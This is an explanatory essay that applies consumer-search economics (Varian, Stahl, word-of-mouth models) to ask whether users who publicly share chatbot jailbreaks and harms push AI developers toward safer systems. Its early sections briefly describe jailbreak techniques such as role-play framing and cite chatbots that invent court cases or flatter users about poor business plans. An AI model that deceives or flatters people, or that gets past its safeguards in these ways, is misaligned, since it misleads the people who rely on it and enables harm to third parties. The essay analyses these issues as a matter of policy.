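# Do users who share jailbreaks and harms discipline AI developers as informed shoppers discipline prices?

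## What would it mean for users to discipline an AI developer?

A shopper who never compares prices can still pay less because other shoppers do. A shop that charges everyone the same has to keep its prices low enough to hold the customers who would otherwise go elsewhere, and customers who don't compare pay those prices too. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, describes an old intuition in economics that informed buyers help to protect the rest, so the state needs to step in only where too few buyers are informed.

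Companies that build AI chatbots seem to be in a similar position. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accept the answers they get, but a few test the systems and post what they find on forums and social media, where many more read it. If a developer feared that those readers would leave, it would have a reason to make its system safer, and people who had never tested anything would get the safer system too. The comparison could fail for several reasons, however. Safety isn't a single number like price, some users want less of it while every buyer wants a lower price, and part of the harm falls on people who have never used a chatbot.

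### Terms

Discipline, in the economic sense, is a change in conduct that a seller makes because it would otherwise lose business or money. Customers discipline a baker if he cuts the price of bread because they have started buying elsewhere, but not if he cuts it because flour has become cheaper. Courts and regulators can also cost a seller money, so discipline by users is the narrower case in which the loss would come from users' own choices about what to use and pay for.

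Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two ways customers can respond when quality falls: exit, which means taking their business away, and voice, which means speaking up. A post about a chatbot's failure is voice. It can lead to discipline if users also leave or there is a believable threat that they will. A developer might also act on a complaint out of embarrassment, or because its engineers care about the work. In that case, users have influenced the developer without disciplining it.

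A searcher is a buyer who spends time or money finding out a seller's price. A free-rider relies instead on what searchers pass on, for example by asking a colleague where she bought her washing machine and what she paid. Buyers who neither search nor ask anyone can also gain if the shop charges everyone the same price.

Among AI users, the closest equivalent to a searcher is a prober, a user who tests a deployed (publicly available) system to find out where it fails or what a user can make it do. The likeness is imperfect because a searcher knows in advance what to look for. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) contrasts a buyer who knows that prices vary but not which shop is cheapest with a buyer who has no idea that a drug has dangerous side effects. The paper mainly analyzes buyers who know roughly what their options are, because economists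 had not yet solved the theoretical problems that the other case raises. Faults in AI systems often resemble the side effect, in that nobody knows to ask about them until somebody stumbles on one.

Much probing targets safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop its system from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or using a filter to scan questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the system that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play or writing it in code.

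### Three kinds of finding

Users share different kinds of information about an AI system, which give readers different reasons to keep using it or stop.

Some findings concern faults that hurt the user, such as when a chatbot invents a court case that the user relies on, or flatters the user by praising a poor business plan. News of such a fault works much like news of a high price, because people who hear it would prefer a system without the fault, and a rival can win them over by offering one. The comparison is weaker for flattery than for false answers, since a user who enjoys the praise may not consider it a fault.

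A jailbreak gives users something the developer blocks. Someone who finds one on a forum and wants what it unlocks has no reason to leave over the weak safeguard, and may choose the system because of it. The closest match in shopping is a discount code that a shop never meant to release. Customers share the code and want it to keep working, but the shop cancels it because every use costs money. A developer may suffer no such direct loss, since it collects the subscription fee either way. Some customers would still object to the weak safeguard. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, does not want visitors to coax it into abuse.

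Third-party harm falls on someone other than the user and the developer. For example, a pupil makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a fraudster drafts a convincing letter to a pensioner. The victim may not be a customer of the developer, and so may have no business to withdraw. Pressure then has to come from users who care enough about the victim to go elsewhere, as some shoppers avoid a clothing brand after reading about conditions in its factories.

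One event can belong to more than one of these kinds. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the industry consortium MLCommons distinguishes a hazard, which is a category of harm such as violent crime or self-harm, from an attack, which is the technique used to get the harmful answer. A safety evaluation gives the system a hazardous request in its original wording, while a jailbreak evaluation disguises the same request and measures whether the system's behaviour gets worse. A system can therefore fail without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak can produce something minor, such as a rude poem. When a jailbreak produces a usable scam letter, the user is satisfied and a stranger is harmed, whereas the shopper who buys an overpriced loaf bears the loss.

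### Five conditions

Schwartz and Wilde were writing about the fine print of consumer contracts as well as about prices, so their reasoning already extends to qualities that buyers seldom inspect. They argued that lawmakers were wrong to ask whether the typical buyer knows enough. What matters is whether sellers compete hard enough for the buyers who do know. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, call this the "informed minority" hypothesis, and it holds only in certain circumstances. For AI, where findings also have to spread from user to user, shared findings would discipline a developer under five conditions:

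1. Some users look.
2. What they find reaches other users.
3. Those others can compare developers and want the safer system.
4. The developer cannot treat informed users differently from uninformed ones.
5. The developer's best reply is to improve the product.

A shopper who compares the price of coffee in three supermarkets spends half an hour on it, and a teacher who asks a chatbot one history question in ten wordings, to see whether it invents sources, spends an evening. Even for prices, it is unclear how many people must make this effort to discipline sellers. Schwartz and Wilde recall the debate over the Truth in Lending Act, which made American lenders disclose the cost of credit. Senator Douglas, its chief sponsor, held that 10 percent of buyers could police the market if they were cost-conscious. A national commission wanted between a third and a half of buyers to know about interest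 rates, and some of those to shop around. Neither Douglas nor the commission justified their figure. Probing may need fewer people than price search, since one person can find a fault that affects every user of a system, whereas people have to check prices shop by shop and week by week.

Users then have to tell others what they found, as when a neighbour mentions that the pharmacy across the road sells the same tablets for half the price. Word of mouth here includes posts in online communities as well as talk between friends. AI failures usually spread as screenshots. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, recall the viral tweet that showed Google's AI search feature recommending glue for pizza sauce. A ridiculous failure may well spread further than a serious one. The neighbour's report about the tablets is also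 easy to check, whereas readers have trouble telling a chatbot's one-off answer from a regular fault, because it can answer the same question differently each time.

A buyer needs to know about more than one seller to choose between them. A comparer knows the offers of at least two sellers and takes the best one, while a captive buyer knows only one seller's offer. Free-riders are not necessarily captive, and Atayev and Janssen (2024) argue in *Information Acquisition and Diffusion in Markets* that hearing from friends makes free-riders more likely to compare prices. In a supermarket, labels that give the price per 100 grams let a shopper compare two jars of different sizes. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a similar comparison for AI. In it, the research organisation FAR.AI publishes how well different developers' safeguards withstand widely available jailbreaks. It covers help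 with cyberattacks and with weapons, from chemical to nuclear. These are mostly dangers to other people, so users learn little from the ranking about their own risk.

Some people who compare AI systems won't want the safer one. A reader who is tired of refusals could use the same ranking to find the weakest safeguards. Schwartz and Wilde saw a similar problem with contracts, where competition for searchers protects nonsearchers only if the two groups want similar things. If the people who read contracts were all happy to bear more risk for a lower price, everyone else would get riskier contracts too. Schwartz and Wilde thought this was a small worry for contract terms because they knew of no evidence that searchers always chose one sort of clause. The worry is harder to dismiss for AI, since some people probe systems because they want what the safeguards block.

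A shop that could recognise bargain hunters would offer them a low price and charge everyone else more. Schwartz and Wilde thought this sorting was usually too expensive in mass markets. Armstrong describes a case where it is cheap because informed buyers use a price-comparison website, the others walk into a shop, and the seller sets a separate price for each group. The informed buyers then don't lower the price for everyone else. A developer could divide its users similarly, with a more accurate model for business clients that test before they sign and a cheaper model for people on the free plan. It could also fix a fault only in the product where a journalist found it.

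A seller under pressure from informed shoppers can respond without lowering its prices. Armstrong considers sellers that present their prices in a different format from their rivals', so that confused buyers pick more or less at random and prices stay up. Armstrong cites the Royal Mail's parcel charges, which depend on length, width, depth and weight, as a tariff that some customers may struggle to compare with others. A developer that learns of a shared jailbreak can make a repair, which is a change to the model or its safeguards that removes the fault. The repair may be narrow, blocking only the wording in the post, or general, blocking reworded versions too. But the developer can also close the prober's account, forbid testing in its terms of use, or spend the money on advertising instead. The free-rider gets a safer system only if a real improvement suits the developer better than any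 of these alternatives.

### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence of discipline would be internal messages or court papers in which a developer said it improved its system for everyone because it lost users after reports of a jailbreak or harm spread. Companies seldom publish such records, so the case for discipline usually has to rely on patterns in developers' behavior.

A useful comparison would pair two similarly serious faults, one that users made public and one reported privately. If the developer fixed the public fault sooner or more thoroughly, publicity probably made a difference. But the developer might have acted for reasons other than fear of losing customers. A public jailbreak is more dangerous than a secret one because more people can use it, so a developer that cared only about preventing harm would also fix it sooner. The case for discipline would be stronger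 if developers acted faster where users could easily switch to a rival, or where the users who had heard about the fault brought in more revenue.

Users can discipline an AI developer without leaving it. A developer that expects to lose users over unrepaired faults may repair them so promptly that nobody leaves. Similarly, when every shop already charges the lowest price it can sustain, shoppers gain nothing by switching. Few departures are therefore consistent with either strong discipline or none. It would be much better evidence against discipline if a developer left a serious fault unrepaired for months and lost no users, even though most of them had heard about it.

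A rise in use after a jailbreak became known would also count against the claim that users discipline developers over safety. If users left a developer because it had tightened its safeguards, they would be disciplining it in a sense, but they would be pushing it towards a less safe product.

Crediting users with a change in a developer's behavior requires ruling out other causes in every case. Bakos and colleagues caution that sellers may behave well even where informed buyers are too few to matter, most notably out of concern for their reputation. AI developers also face pressure from regulators, courts, investors and their own staff, so a repair that comes two weeks after a viral post but one day after a regulator's letter is poor evidence of users' power. Concern for reputation counts as discipline by users when a developer fears losing future customers, but not when it is worried about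 legislators, and its behavior may look the same from outside in both cases.

Evidence about one kind of finding also doesn't apply well to another. Even if we proved that complaints about false answers had led to more accurate models, we still wouldn't know whether any developer would lose customers over a faked photograph of someone who has never used its product.

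## Why do shoppers who never compare prices gain from those who do?

### The Diamond paradox

When buyers can see every price without searching, two sellers of the same product are enough to push its price down to cost, because whichever charges more sells nothing. But Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, found that when buyers learn a shop's price only by going there, even a little trouble or expense in visiting another shop can let every seller charge as much as a monopolist would. Economists call this the Diamond paradox.

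Suppose many shops sell the same headphones, which cost the shops nothing to supply, and every buyer would pay up to £100. A buyer sees the first shop's price for free, but going on to another shop costs £2 in time and bus fares. If all the shops charge £40 and one raises its price to £41, a buyer who is already there will pay it rather than spend £2 to save £1. Every shop therefore gains by charging £41, and once buyers expect that price everywhere, they will accept £42. The price keeps rising until it reaches £100, the most that anyone will pay.

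A shop can't gain by cutting its price either. People in other shops don't see the cut, and those who have already walked in would have paid £100 anyway. Anderson and Renault (2016), in *Firm pricing with consumer search*, find it puzzling that the result holds however small the search cost and however many shops there are, and that it implies nobody ever visits a second shop, since buyers expect the same price there.

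Diamond acknowledged that he chose many of his assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. One was that a shop's prices this week don't affect how many people come in later. He expected that if shops could lose visitors by becoming known as expensive, the price would settle between cost and the monopoly level.

Anderson and Renault explain that the paradox survives even when some buyers have lower search costs than others, provided that everyone's cost is above some minimum. If no buyer will cross the road to save less than 10p, every shop can still add 5p. If the first visit also costs money, the market may disappear. Atayev and Janssen show that an equilibrium without any sales then always exists, since nobody will spend £2 on a bus to pay £100 for headphones worth £100 to them.

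### What changes when some buyers compare

*A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) avoids this result by assuming that some buyers, the comparers, know all the prices. Varian suggests thinking of them as people who read the stores' advertisements in the weekly newspaper and go to the cheapest store. The rest, the captive buyers, walk into a store at random and buy if the price is acceptable.

No single price can last in such a market. If two sellers both charged £40, either could charge £39 and win all the comparers. But they won't undercut each other down to cost, because each can always give up on the comparers and charge its captive buyers £100. In Varian's model, each seller instead varies its price unpredictably from week to week, as shops do when they hold sales, because a rival could slightly undercut a predictable price.

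The two-seller case shows how much captive buyers gain. Let v be the highest price that buyers accept, m the share of buyers who compare prices, and F(p) the probability that a seller charges p or less. Suppose the product costs nothing to supply and the captive buyers split evenly, so each seller has (1 − m)/2 of them.

A seller that charges v sells only to its captive buyers, because its rival will be cheaper. It earns

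v(1 − m)/2.

A seller that charges a lower price p sells to the same captive buyers, and also to all the comparers if its rival charges more than p. The chance of that is 1 − F(p), so on average the seller earns

p[(1 − m)/2 + m(1 − F(p))].

The two amounts must be equal. If one price earned more than another, sellers would stop charging the less profitable one. Setting them equal and solving for F(p) gives

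F(p) = 1 + h − hv/p, where h = (1 − m)/(2m).

The ratio h is the number of captive buyers each seller has for every comparer in the market. The lowest price a seller ever charges is hv/(1 + h), the point at which F(p) is zero. Below that, winning every comparer would not make up for the discount to captive buyers. To find the average price, we multiply each price by its density, hv/p², and integrate from the lowest price up to v:

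average price = hv ln(1 + 1/h),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Varian's own two-store example a third of buyers compare, so h is 1 and the average price is about 0.69v. For the £100 headphones, other shares of comparers give these prices:

| Share who compare | h | Lowest price | Average price for captive buyers | Average price for comparers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | £82 | £90 | £87 |
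| 50% | 0.5 | £33 | £55 | £45 |
| 80% | 0.125 | £11 | £27 | £18 |

Shoppers who never compare prices pay less than £100 because the seller can't tell them apart from those who do. A seller that charges £60 to attract shoppers who compare must also accept £60 from people who would have paid £100. If the seller could charge each group a different price, those who never compare would pay £100.

Armstrong shows that sellers in this model make the same combined profit as if they charged captive buyers the full price and gave comparers the product free. Captive buyers must therefore save, in total, the amount that comparers pay. When half of buyers compare, for example, comparers pay £45 on average and captive buyers save £45.

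In the model, the average price falls gradually as more buyers compare, with no threshold at which the market suddenly becomes competitive. While few people compare, each extra 1 percent of buyers who do so lowers the average price by about 1 percent, or lowers the seller's margin by that much if the product costs something to supply. In this model, Senator Douglas's 10 percent of cost-conscious borrowers would save the others only about a tenth of the margin that a monopoly lender could charge.

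### When captive buyers could look elsewhere

Varian's captive buyers can't visit a second shop. Stahl (1989), in *Oligopolistic Pricing with Sequential Consumer Search*, lets them do so at a cost, as in Diamond's model, while a group he calls shoppers see all prices for free. He found that prices fall smoothly from the monopoly level to the sellers' cost as the share of shoppers rises from none to all buyers.

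Captive buyers can gain much more if they are able to look elsewhere. A buyer who knows one price will accept it if it is no higher than the average price plus the cost of another visit, so no seller charges more than that. Suppose another visit costs £10 and half of buyers are shoppers. The highest price is then about £22 and the average is about £12, compared with an average of £55 in Varian's version. If only 10 percent are shoppers, prices are so high everywhere that another visit isn't worth £10, and the average stays at £90. Even when being able to look elsewhere lowers prices, captive buyers never do so, because sellers keep their prices just low enough to stop them leaving.

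Adding sellers can hurt captive buyers, who never compare prices, even though the market looks more competitive. A seller with three rivals is less likely to be the cheapest than a seller with one, so it has more reason to set a high price and sell only to its captive customers. If half of buyers compare prices in Varian's model, going from two sellers to four raises the average price captive buyers pay from £55 to about £65 and lowers the average for those who compare from £45 to about £35.

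So far the share of buyers who compare has been fixed, but people can also choose whether to compare. If comparing takes effort that each buyer values at £5, Armstrong's calculations imply that about 95 percent will compare. They pay just under £5 on average for the headphones, while the rest pay just under £10. These buyers don't compare because the saving would be worth no more to them than the effort. If everyone compared, all the prices would be the same and comparing would save nothing. Armstrong argues that too few people compare, since each ignores the benefit to other buyers.

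A rule meant to protect captive buyers can therefore also leave them worse off. Armstrong considers capping prices at a quarter of what buyers are willing to pay, which would be £25 for the headphones. The difference between what comparers and captive buyers pay also shrinks to a quarter of its previous size, so comparing is no longer worth £5 of effort. Everyone stops comparing, and both sellers charge £25 to buyers who had previously spent about £10, including the effort.

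### Evidence from real markets

Armstrong reports an experiment by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton in which people set prices for computerised buyers, and the results closely matched the predictions of Varian's model. Real markets are harder to study because researchers need to know how many buyers are informed, and need that number to change for reasons unrelated to the price.

Life insurance in the 1990s came close to meeting both conditions. Websites that compared prices for term life policies, which pay out only if the holder dies within a set period, mostly started in 1996. They gave buyers dozens of quotes in seconds, but buyers still had to get the policy from the insurer. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, Brown and Goolsbee (2000) examined almost 11,000 policies sold between 1992 and 1997. The insurance records didn't show who had used the websites, so Brown and Goolsbee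 used a survey of nearly 100,000 Americans to estimate how likely each buyer was to be online, based on characteristics such as age and state.

When internet use in a group rose by 10 percentage points, the group paid up to 5 percent less for term life insurance. Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the internet cut term prices by 8 to 15 percent overall, which was worth at least $115 million a year to buyers.

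Two comparisons make it unlikely that something else, such as longer lives among internet users, explains the fall in term prices. Growing internet use had no significant effect on term prices before the websites existed. It also had no significant effect on the price of whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and which the websites didn't compare. Both kinds of policy had become about 7 percent cheaper between 1992 and 1995, but only term prices fell sharply after that.

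The theory also predicts that prices vary little when almost nobody compares or almost everybody does, and more in between. As predicted, Brown and Goolsbee found that price variation within a group grew until about 5 percent of its members had researched insurance online, then shrank.

The study is weaker evidence that captive buyers gained. A group's average price would also fall if the people who used the websites found cheaper policies and everyone else paid the same as before. Brown and Goolsbee noted that some of their estimates were large enough to suggest other buyers benefited too. But they didn't pursue the point, because they knew only what share of each group had researched insurance online, not what share of the group's insurance buyers had.

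Petrol stations provide a better test of that, because a station normally charges every driver the same price. *Information and Price Dispersion* (Pennerstorfer, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2015) studied Austrian stations between 1999 and 2005, before drivers could compare petrol prices online. The researchers treated long-distance commuters as the informed buyers, since these drivers see the prices along their route every day without making a special trip. They used census data to find how many people drove to work between each pair of municipalities, and mapping software to identify the stations those commuters would pass.

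Pennerstorfer and colleagues found lower prices at petrol stations where more of the potential customers were commuters, who can compare prices along their route. A retired driver who only uses one of these stations would pay the lower price too. People don't choose where to work because petrol prices vary along the way, so high prices are unlikely to have created the informed buyers. Stations on commuter routes could still differ from others in ways that affect prices, although the researchers argue that they could adequately account for such differences.

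An Israeli regulation required supermarkets to post online the prices of everything in their physical stores. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, compared changes in these prices with changes in several control groups. They estimated that the regulation lowered prices by 4 to 5 percent, mainly in the more expensive chains. Chains also began charging similar prices in all their branches, which would have helped shoppers whose local branch had few competitors.

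Very few of those shoppers can have compared the prices themselves, since Ater and Rigbi found that consumers seldom visited the price-comparison websites. Journalists used the new data to run large price surveys, which discount chains then quoted in their advertisements. The number of people who compare prices may therefore matter less than how many others learn the results through advertisements or friends.

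### Where more informed buyers did not lower prices

Some early studies of online shopping found no sign that easier comparison lowered prices. Brown and Goolsbee mention work by Lee on cars and by Bailey on books, CDs and software that suggested prices were higher online than in ordinary shops. Later studies of books and CDs found that online prices were the same or lower. None of these studies could show whether the internet had also lowered prices in ordinary shops, because they took those prices as given.

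Sellers can also make comparison harder again. Pennerstorfer and colleagues cite research by Ellison and Ellison on online sellers that use "bait and switch", advertising a cheap item and then steering buyers towards a more expensive one. A buyer who has seen every advertised price may still not know what each seller will charge.

Collusion can remove the captive buyers' protection completely. Suppose the two headphone sellers agree to charge £100, and each threatens to go back to competing if the other cheats. In Armstrong's analysis, they can keep the price at £100 if each values a pound of profit next period at 50p or more today, whatever share of buyers compare. A larger share of comparers increases the gain from secretly cutting the price, but it also lowers profits in the price war that follows, and the two effects cancel exactly.

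More comparers may also fail to help if captive buyers have to pay for their first visit to a shop. *A Note on Costly Sequential Search and Oligopoly Pricing* adds this cost to Stahl's model and describes an equilibrium in which some captive buyers visit one shop and others stay at home. Captive buyers must be indifferent between the two, so the average price plus the cost of the visit must equal what the product is worth to them. If the headphones are worth £100 to them and a visit costs £2, the average price is £98. Extra comparers would push the price down, but the lower price would bring more captive buyers into the shops, which would lead sellers to raise it again. This outcome is more likely when there are few comparers or many sellers.

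Better-informed buyers can even raise prices when their information is about which product suits them. Armstrong considers two products, each of which may be useless to a given buyer. Buyers who can't tell in advance treat the two as interchangeable and choose the cheaper one, so the sellers must compete hard on price. Buyers who know that only one will suit them won't switch to the other for a lower price. If each product has an even chance of suiting a buyer, and a buyer values a suitable product at £100, the sellers together make no profit when no buyer can tell what suits them and £50 per buyer when every buyer can.

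## What changes when shoppers learn prices from friends?

In the models of Varian and Stahl, shoppers don't tell each other prices. Atayev and Janssen, in the *International Economic Review*, found that when every search costs something, competition can depend entirely on the buyers who wait to hear from friends, even though these free-riders do less research of their own.

### Searching now or waiting for news

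Suppose two sellers offer the £100 headphones from the earlier examples. A buyer can search at once, paying a search cost s to visit one seller at random. She then sees its price and can either buy or pay s again to visit the other. Or she can wait and hear what her friends found.

Waiting takes no effort, but she gets her headphones later. The model therefore multiplies her gain by a discount d between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a purchase that would leave her £50 better off today is worth £45 after the wait. The faster news travels, the closer d is to 1. If none of her friends searched, she has to search after all.

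A buyer who searches at once always buys from the first seller she visits. As in Stahl's model, no seller charges more than the average price plus the cost of another visit, so she has no reason to look further. Only free-riders compare prices. A free-rider may have one friend who went to the first seller and another who went to the second, in which case she knows both prices without visiting either seller and buys at the lower one.

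A seller that raises its price slightly keeps all its searchers and loses only free-riders who have heard about its rival. A buyer who has heard about only one seller is as captive as a buyer who walked into its shop, even if ten friends told her about it. Only buyers who hear about two sellers discipline prices. In the 2019 version of their paper, Atayev and Janssen note that if every buyer has only one friend, nobody can compare prices and the market has no sales.

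### How many buyers search

Let q be the share of buyers who search at once. It can't be 100 percent, because then nobody would compare prices, both sellers would charge £100, and searching would not be worth the trouble. In a working market, q can't be zero either, because the buyers who wait would have nobody to learn prices from. So some buyers must search at once while others wait, and since all buyers are alike, the two choices must be equally good.

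In the full model, the number of friends varies from person to person. The formulas are simpler if everyone has k friends. The chance that none of them searched is A = (1 − q)^k. The chance that none of them visited one particular seller is B = (1 − q/2)^k, because half of the searchers go to each. A free-rider therefore hears about both sellers with probability 1 + A − 2B. Searching and waiting are equally good when

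(1 − d)(v − average price) = (1 − dA)s + d(1 + A − 2B)(average price − average lower price),

where v is what the headphones are worth to the buyer and the "average lower price" is the average of the cheaper of the two sellers' prices. The left side is what a buyer loses by getting her bargain late. The right side is what she gains by waiting. She saves the search cost, unless none of her friends searched, and she pays the lower price if she hears about both sellers.

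The sellers' prices depend on the same ratio h as in Varian's model, the number of captive buyers each seller has for every comparer. Here it is

h = [q/2 + d(1 − q)(B − A/2)] / [d(1 − q)(1 + A − 2B)].

The numerator counts one seller's captive buyers: its half of the searchers, the free-riders who have heard only about that seller, and half of the free-riders who heard nothing and had to search later. The denominator counts the free-riders who have heard about both sellers. The discount d appears because sellers, too, value a later sale less. The average price is still h ln(1 + 1/h) times the highest price sellers charge.

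Suppose half of buyers search at once and d is 0.9. If everyone has two friends, only an eighth of free-riders hear about both sellers, because both friends must have searched and gone to different sellers. About 6 in every 100 buyers can therefore compare prices, the ratio h is about 7.9, and the average price is 94 percent of the highest price. If everyone has ten friends, about 44 in every 100 buyers can compare, h falls to about 0.69, and the average price falls to 62 percent of the highest.

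This calculation holds the share of searchers and the highest price fixed, but in the model both adjust. Suppose a search costs £5 and everyone has ten friends. If half of buyers searched, the highest price would be about £13 and the average about £8. At such low prices, a buyer who waited would lose about £9 through the delay and gain only about £6. More buyers would therefore search at once, fewer would compare, and prices would rise. Solving the equations together shows where this process stops:

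| Cost of a search | Friends each | Share who search at once | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2 | 94% | £77 |
| £2 | 10 | 97% | £74 |
| £5 | 2 | none | no sales |
| £5 | 10 | 86% | £36 |

When a search costs £2, eight more friends lower the average price by only £3, because almost everyone prefers to search. When it costs £5, the market works only with the extra friends. Atayev and Janssen also ran simulations in which some buyers had far more friends than others. With a £5 search cost on the £100 scale, the average price was around half as high in a moderately dense network as in a sparse one.

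In both the simulations and the table, having more friends also leads more buyers to search, even though well-connected people might be expected to leave the work to others. When more buyers can compare prices, prices are lower and closer together, so waiting for the better of two prices saves less.

### Where word of mouth stops helping

The table also shows that buyers can be better off when searching costs more. When each buyer has ten friends, a searcher spends about £76 in total if a search costs £2 and about £41 if it costs £5. More people wait when the cost is higher, and those who wait are the ones who compare prices. As the cost of a search falls towards zero, almost everyone searches instead of waiting, so almost nobody compares prices and the price approaches £100.

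This is a slightly different form of the Diamond paradox, and word of mouth doesn't remove the no-sales equilibrium either. Whether buyers end up there can depend on how many of them search at first. With ten friends each and a £5 search cost, the equations have another solution, in which about 6 percent of buyers search. If slightly fewer searched, too little news would circulate to keep prices down, more buyers would stop searching, and the market would move towards no sales. Above 6 percent, buyers gain more by searching than by waiting, and the share who search rises towards 86 percent. Free-riders therefore do all the comparing, but they need a minimum number of searchers to supply them with news.

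Even if each buyer has an unlimited number of friends, the average price in the £5 example stays at about £36, above the sellers' cost. If prices fell to almost nothing, a buyer who waited to hear from friends would save little more than the £5 search cost, while delaying a purchase worth nearly £100 to her. Many buyers would rather search at once and take the first price they saw, which would let sellers raise prices again. Atayev and Janssen found much the same when news could travel beyond direct friends to everyone connected through the network.

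Buyers may also know how many friends they have before they decide whether to search. In that case, people with few friends search, while people with many wait because they can expect to hear more. Atayev and Janssen point out that buyers as a whole would do better if the best-connected people searched instead. Their news would reach more of the others, so more buyers would compare prices and fewer would wait without hearing one.

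Sellers sometimes benefit when news of prices travels faster. Atayev and Janssen simulated a market with a £5 search cost and up to 100 friends per buyer. As news got faster, the average price always fell, but profits rose before they fell. When news is very slow, free-riders take a long time to buy, and speeding it up brings their purchases forward by enough to make up for the lower price. Beyond a certain speed, the lower price matters more, and sellers would prefer slower news. An AI developer that discouraged users from posting faults could have a similar motive, although the simulation dealt with prices rather than faults.

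Even buyers can lose if news travels too fast. In the simulation, sales stopped altogether once d rose above about 0.94. If news arrived instantly, nobody would pay for a search that a friend might make for them, so nobody would have any prices to share.

### Why more talk can also raise prices

In *Talking, Searching, and Pricing*, Galeotti (2010) reached a gloomier conclusion. When buyers talk to each other more, they search less themselves, and if searching is cheap, sellers respond by competing less on price. When buyers can pay for more contact with others, making that contact cheaper also weakens competition.

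An earlier working paper, Galeotti (2004), *Consumers Networks and Search Equilibria*, shows how this can happen. Again there are two sellers, but buyers decide in advance how many prices to ask for, as a homeowner might request quotes from one roofer or two. Each quote costs something, and afterwards everyone shares what they have learned with their friends. When quotes are cheap, some buyers ask one seller and the rest ask both. If a roof repair is worth £100 to everyone, costs the roofers nothing, and each quote takes £1 worth of effort, Galeotti's equations give these results:

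| Friends each | Share who ask both sellers | Share who end up knowing both prices | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 99.5% | £1.50 |
| 1 | 64% | 94% | £12 |
| 2 | 25% | 90% | £17 |

When a buyer has more friends to ask, seeking a second quote is less useful, since a friend may supply it anyway. Enough buyers stop seeking second quotes that fewer end up knowing both prices, even though everyone has more people to ask. Buyers save some effort but lose more through higher prices.

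When quotes are more expensive, buyers choose between asking one seller and asking nobody, and having more friends lowers the price. At £7.50 per quote, going from one friend to two reduces the average price from about £62 to about £57. In a revised version of *Consumers Networks and Search Equilibria*, Galeotti (2005) attributes the reversal to the risk that free-riders take. When quotes are cheap, everyone gets at least one price, so relying on friends for another is fairly safe. When quotes are expensive, a buyer who asks nobody may hear no price and go without, so buyers rely on friends less readily. Even so, in the £7.50 example, the share of buyers who go without rises from under 1 percent with one friend to about 3 percent with two.

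As the search cost disappears, prices fall to the competitive level in Galeotti's model but rise to the monopoly level in Atayev and Janssen's. The predictions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what a searcher can do. Galeotti's buyers choose how many sellers to ask before seeing any price, so they can compare prices by searching. If a buyer asks for one quote instead of two because she trusts her friends to provide the other, the market may lose a comparison. Atayev and Janssen's buyers see one price before deciding whether to look for another, and sellers set prices so that they never look further. When one of these buyers stops searching and waits to hear from friends, she may add a comparison.

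Atayev and Janssen argue that their assumption suits most shops, where customers see a price before they decide whether to go elsewhere. That seems right for headphones. Galeotti's assumption fits a roof repair better, since a quote may take days to arrive and a homeowner with a leak can't wait for each one before asking for the next.

The models also give different results for very dense networks, this time because only some of them give buyers a first price for free. In Galeotti's 2010 article, every buyer gets one free price. With enough friends, she is almost certain to hear the other price too, so everybody compares and sellers charge no more than their costs. Atayev (2021), in *Truly Costly Search and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, tested the effect of the free price by returning to Galeotti's earlier model, in which even the first quote costs something. As the number of friends grows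 without limit, the share of buyers who search falls towards zero, but prices stay above the sellers' costs.

In the £7.50 example, Atayev's formulas imply an average price of about £56 with unlimited friends, only slightly less than with two. Because so few people search, a buyer hears only about two quotes on average, however many people she knows. Around 12 percent of buyers hear no prices from friends, 45 percent hear one seller's price, and 43 percent hear both sellers' prices.

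### Copying what others bought

People often learn what others bought without learning the price, as when a commuter sees which headphones other passengers wear. Garcia and Shelegia (2015), in *Consumer Search with Observational Learning*, studied buyers who see only which of two products the previous customer chose. Each buyer first visits the shop that sells that product, where she learns its price and how much she likes it. She can then buy it or take the trouble to visit the other shop.

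A seller that cuts its price gains more than the extra sale, because the next customer will now visit its shop first. She may buy there too, which leads the customer after her to start at the same shop. Garcia and Shelegia call the total of these later sales the social multiplier of demand.

Copying can reduce prices a lot. Suppose everyone buys one of two products, each equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £100 to a given buyer. The products cost nothing to supply, and sellers care as much about later customers as about early ones. If a second visit costs £8, copying reduces the price from £62.50 to £52.50. If it costs £32, few people look further, so the price is about £83 without copying, but copying reduces it to £30. At that cost, 64 percent of buyers take whichever product they see first, so each extra sale leads on average to about 1.8 more.

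When the second visit costs almost £50, hardly anyone compares sellers, yet prices fall nearly to the sellers' costs. The few people who do compare decide where everyone after them will shop, so sellers compete fiercely for them. Garcia and Shelegia found that copying lowers prices by a larger proportion when there are more sellers.

In Garcia and Shelegia's market, a buyer can benefit from hearing about only one seller. A lower price wins extra customers, who then attract others. In Atayev and Janssen's model, hearing about only one seller gave a buyer no protection. Searchers there pick a shop at random and always buy from it, so a seller that cuts its price gets no more searchers, and no more people hear about it. Word of mouth can therefore discipline a seller by telling people about its rival, or by sending more customers to the seller with the better offer.

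Garcia and Shelegia's basic model assumes that buyers copy each other. Both sellers charge the same price in equilibrium, so a buyer has no reason to start where the last one bought. They defend the assumption with other researchers' field evidence. For example, restaurant customers were more likely to order dishes presented as popular, and films that did unexpectedly well in their first week later attracted larger audiences. If buyers instead deliberately avoided the previous customer's choice, prices would rise, and at the highest search costs they would be double what they are without copying.

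In the published version, Garcia and Shelegia (2018) assume that buyers have similar tastes, so the previous customer's choice is useful information. This gives buyers a reason to copy, but they also search less and react less to price changes. Prices can still fall as low as the sellers' costs.

Shoppers who learn from each other can also copy each other into choosing the wrong seller. Lukyanov and Azova (2025), in *Herding Prices*, modelled two competing sellers whose customers watch each other, and found that these "wrong cascades" happen with positive probability. They become rarer as each buyer's own information gets more accurate or as searching gets easier. Easier search therefore helps buyers here, even though it weakens competition in Atayev and Janssen's model.

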